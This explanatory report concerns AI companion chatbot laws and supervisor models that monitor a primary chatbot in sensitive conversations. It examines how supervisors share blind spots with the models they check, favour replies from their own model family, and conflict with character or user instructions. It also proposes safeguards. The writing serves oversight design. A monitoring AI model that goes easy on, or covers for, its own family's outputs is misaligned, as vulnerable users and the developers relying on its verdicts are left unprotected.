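| California's SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Repeated notices for children | Refer the child, and notify a parent or offer a direct link to a helpline if the danger is imminent |

The first two rows follow the texts in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The details for Washington and Oregon come from Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). Gluck notes that Oregon's law doesn't define the further intervention, so it is unclear whether a nudge or a redirect would count.

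Adam's Law comes closest to requiring disclosure of a supervisor. If a child's account is linked to a parent's, the company must warn the child that a parent may hear about signs of danger, and must tell the child when it notifies the parent. The child therefore learns about the alert but not about any change to the chatbot's reply. SB 243 and the Washington and Oregon laws also require companies to publish their procedures for suicide risk. A user who reads them may learn that a supervisor exists, but not whether it affected a particular conversation.

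California, Oregon and Washington will also require companies to disclose how often they refer users to crisis services. These counts needn't include nudges, redirects or rewrites. If a company replaced some visible crisis notices with hidden changes to replies, it could appear to have fewer emergencies even if its supervisor intervened just as often.

Legislators have paid more attention to the reminder that a chatbot isn't human. In *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York lawmaker Alex Bores told Gothamist that the reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius, as described earlier, fear that it can distress people who are already most attached. The wording may matter. A New York State Senate bill would have required a statement in large capital letters that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion", but the law that passed requires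 only a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human.

Press reports can overstate these duties. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law lets a company instead give the child a direct connection to a helpline. The company must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

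California's protections may also have a gap. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law repeals SB 243's rules for known minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. The repeal appears to take effect in January 2027, six months before most of the replacement rules do.

New York's law for minors could cause a more serious problem for live supervision. It bars a chatbot from using what a minor said about his health or well-being more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, which is what ChatGPT's safety summaries are designed to do. If the man who asked about sleeping pills on Thursday were 17 and lived in New York, the law would seem to prohibit ChatGPT from using Monday's note about his suicidal thoughts. Asking him how he had been since Monday might also break a rule against unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a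 direct response.

California's law avoids this conflict because its limits on memory don't apply to information needed for a child's safety. The New York text has no such exemption, although the state's attorney general can issue rules on how to apply the text. Without an exemption, a company that follows the text literally may have to answer the boy's question about pills as if Monday's conversation had never happened.

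## When the two models share errors or pull apart

A supervisor that is legally allowed to use the whole conversation can still make the same mistake as the primary model. Suppose a man asks for a short story whose narrator writes goodbye letters to his children. The primary model treats this as a creative request and writes the letters. A supervisor with similar training may also treat the request as only a story and approve them. The opposite problem occurs when the supervisor objects, but its advice conflicts with what the app's developer or the user wants.

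### Mistakes that get past both models

The share of bad replies that a supervisor leaves behind is

remaining harm = rate of bad replies × chance that the supervisor misses a reply, given that it is bad.

In SHIELD's test, the two rates were 12.9% and 40.6%, which multiply to the 5.2% discussed earlier. If the miss rate were 60% instead of 40.6%, 7.7% would remain.

The words "given that it is bad" matter because a supervisor may catch most bad replies in a general collection but do worse on those of one particular primary model. That model wrote them because it didn't recognise the problem, and a similar supervisor may not recognise it either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

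both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose each model misjudges 10% of risky conversations. If their errors are unrelated, both would misjudge the same 1% of those conversations. With a correlation of 0.25, that share rises to 3.25%, so the supervisor would miss about a third of the primary model's mistakes instead of a tenth.

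The 0.25 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found when 15 models gave yes-or-no verdicts on claims about numbers, film reviews and other subjects. None of the claims involved a person in distress. The researchers had both models judge the same fixed claims, and suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another wrote.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

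*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models, a pair chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy, using a measure that also takes into account how confident each model is.

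Developers who improve both models will therefore probably see fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain may get past both.

Adding more supervisors doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

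effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, two judges are worth about 1.4. On one set of sentences the panel did about as well as its best member, and on two others it did worse. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong together.

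Some of these errors may be reasonable minority opinions, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about. But clinicians also disagree about sensitive conversations, so the comparison is fair. Kohli's result makes the close agreement between OpenAI's and Anthropic's judges in SIM-VAIL's cross-company check less reassuring, because the judges could have been making the same mistakes.

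Researchers have measured shared blind spots like these, but none of these studies tested whether one model would knowingly cover for another.

### Judges that favour familiar text

A supervisor may also be too lenient towards replies that resemble its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' exam answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

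A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, even without anything like loyalty to the model it is judging. In a sensitive conversation, a supervisor that would itself have told a lonely user "I'm always here for you" may not object when the primary model says it.

Familiar wording also seems to affect a model's judgments. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families choose between two replies at a time, neither of which the judge had written. Each family's replies got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other three judges. Their wording was also about twice as predictable, word for word, to the judge in their own family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

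The preference persists in recent models and on medical subjects. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. For GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was 2.94 places. Showing the models who wrote each answer reduced the average by only about 0.09 places, so hiding the names isn't much of a safeguard.

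In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. These results show that the judges disagree in a predictable direction, but not how often the preferred answer was worse, because doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers.

### Did SHIELD's supervisor spare its own model?

The main supervisor in SHIELD's test was Llama 4 Scout, which had also written a fifth of the replies. The supplementary tables in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* therefore allow a small test of whether it was more lenient toward its own replies.

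| Author of the reply | Worrying replies | Caught by Scout | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| The other four models | 54 | 32 | 59% |

The shares are almost identical, but ten replies are far too few to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from about 31% to 83%. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%, the researchers would have needed about 170 worrying replies from each group. Only one in ten of Scout's replies was worrying, so it would have had to answer about 1,700 prompts.

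Scout may also be unusually strict when judging its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often 12 models wrongly credited an answer with meeting a criterion. On a set of health conversations, Scout made this error 20% less often for its own answers than for those of unrelated models, while GPT-5 made it 54% more often for its own. The SHIELD result might therefore have been different with another supervisor. Claude Sonnet 4 also both wrote and supervised replies in the SHIELD study, but the tables don't separate its verdicts on its own replies from the rest.

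### When the advice contradicts the character or the user

Suppose the woman with the jealous vampire companion writes that she has cancelled dinner with her sister again. The supervisor adds a note asking the vampire to encourage her to go, but his character description calls for him to be delighted that she cancelled.

The primary model might ignore the second model's note and have the vampire gloat, or follow it so closely that the vampire recites advice about social support. Claude's reminders seem to have had a similar effect in some users' conversations, where Claude turned critical after long stretches of warmth. No published study appears to measure how often either failure happens in companion apps.

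The user's wishes can also conflict with the advice. If she has written "Please don't send me hotline numbers, I just want to talk" and the supervisor advises giving one, the primary model can't follow both.

### Whose instructions take priority

Companies that make language models publish rules for such conflicts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the app developer's instructions, the user's requests, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that even the context can override. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) ranks trust in a similar order, with Anthropic first, then operators (the companies that build products on Claude), then users. Anthropic adds that the order isn't strict, because users are entitled to some things that operators can't override.

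Neither order has a separate place for a supervisor model, so how much weight its advice carries depends on how the note reaches the primary model.

| Where the note appears | OpenAI's models | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| In a message from the model's maker | Overrides the developer and the user | Usually outweighs both, if Claude can tell it is genuine |
| In the app developer's instructions | Overrides the user | Usually outweighs the user |
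| In the output of a tool, such as a separate safety program | No authority, unless an instruction grants it some | Information to consider, not a command |

If the vampire runs on an OpenAI model and the app's developer inserts the note as a developer message, the model should follow the note over the character description, because a later instruction overrides a conflicting earlier one at the same level. If the note arrives as a tool's output, the model should follow the character description instead, and the vampire would gloat. The developer can prevent this by stating in the opening instructions that the model must follow the tool's safety advice.

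OpenAI could also run the supervisor itself and add the note as a system message, which would override the character. According to the *Model Spec*, developers may not know that such messages exist. A developer who didn't know would see the vampire character occasionally turn gentle for no visible reason.

The user has the least power in this arrangement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast him. The model should generally do so, because his request outranks OpenAI's default policy against abuse. But if a supervisor adds "be kind to this user" as a developer message, that instruction outranks his request. A supervisor can also override the request of the woman who wants no hotline numbers. This is right if she has just described a plan to kill herself, but hard to justify if she is only sad and has already received the number three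 times.

Claude has more room for judgment. Anthropic wants it to consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and to trust operators less if they ask for clearly harmful behaviour. Claude might therefore decline to celebrate the cancelled dinner even without a note from a supervisor. It might also resist a note that told it to be cold to someone in distress. This protects users from a bad supervisor, but it also makes the effect of a good supervisor's notes harder to predict.

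These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the one it wrote. They also cover only which instruction takes priority, not whether the reply will sound natural. A note that states an aim, such as "find out whether she is safe tonight, in his usual voice", probably makes it easier for the primary model to stay warm than one that dictates a sentence.

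### A supervisor from another company

Gorbett and colleagues found that using another company's model as the supervisor does little to avoid shared mistakes. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. When the two models came from different families, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing the right pair matters far more than choosing different companies.

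Reducing the correlation between the two models' errors could help more when the models seldom make mistakes, because correlation then accounts for a larger proportion of the errors they share. In the earlier example, where each model has an error rate of 10%, reducing the correlation from 0.25 to 0.15 would lower the rate at which both are wrong from 3.25% to 2.35%.

A developer can test whether a supervisor shares the primary model's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against correct answers. A companion app could collect bad replies that its own chatbot has written, have clinicians label them, and measure how many each candidate supervisor catches. The most accurate supervisor may come from the same company as the primary model. Using it would also avoid sending users' most private conversations to a second company.

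### A clinical rubric

Written clinical criteria give the supervisor something specific to look for, which PAIR-SAFE's generic judge lacked when it sent back only 0.39% of drafts. But the criteria don't make the supervisor impartial. Pombal and colleagues found that some models favoured their own answers even on criteria a computer program could check, such as whether code passes a test. In the health conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about four points out of 100 higher than a panel of models did, after adjusting for how strict it was in general.

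The models were especially lenient towards their own answers on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, which are among those a supervisor in a sensitive conversation would need most. However, the standard of comparison was a majority vote among five models, which may also contain shared errors. Ansari and colleagues tested the effect of criteria more directly by removing them, and the average preference hardly changed, from 1.22 to 1.26 places.

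A rubric is still worth having, because a clinician can read and correct it. It should come with a test of whether the supervisor applies it the same way to replies from its own model family as to replies from other models.

### Narrow powers

A developer can also limit what the supervisor may do. For instance, the supervisor could be allowed to prompt the primary model to check on the user's safety or suggest a person to call, but not to rewrite the character or end the conversation. Each note from the supervisor could expire after one reply. With these limits, a mistaken note would lead to one slightly odd reply, and most conflicts with the character would never arise.

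Limiting the supervisor's powers doesn't address the dangers it misses, and leaves it too weak for the worst cases. If the primary model has drafted instructions for suicide, advice isn't enough and the app should withhold the draft. A reasonable compromise is to let the supervisor overrule the character and the user when danger is explicit, and only give advice otherwise.

### Human review of disagreements

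When the two models disagree, the app could send the conversation to a person. This uses reviewers' time well, but it finds only some of the mistakes. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, disagreement exposed about two-fifths of the errors made by the more accurate model in each pair. Both models made the remaining errors, so there was no disagreement to reveal them. Reviewers would also usually see the conversation too late to change the reply, as OpenAI's small team does.

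Some shared errors can be detected without a human checking the answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. In three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. A developer could similarly ask each model whether a reply is safe to send and, separately, whether it is unsafe. But the check would miss the error if both models called a dangerous reply safe and denied that it was unsafe.

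The reviewers should therefore also read some conversations in which neither model objected. A classifier can help choose them. Gorbett and colleagues trained one that scored a shared mistake higher than a correct verdict about 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims, but only about 65% of the time on new ones. Part of the sample should be random, since such a classifier is most likely to overlook new kinds of dangerous conversations.
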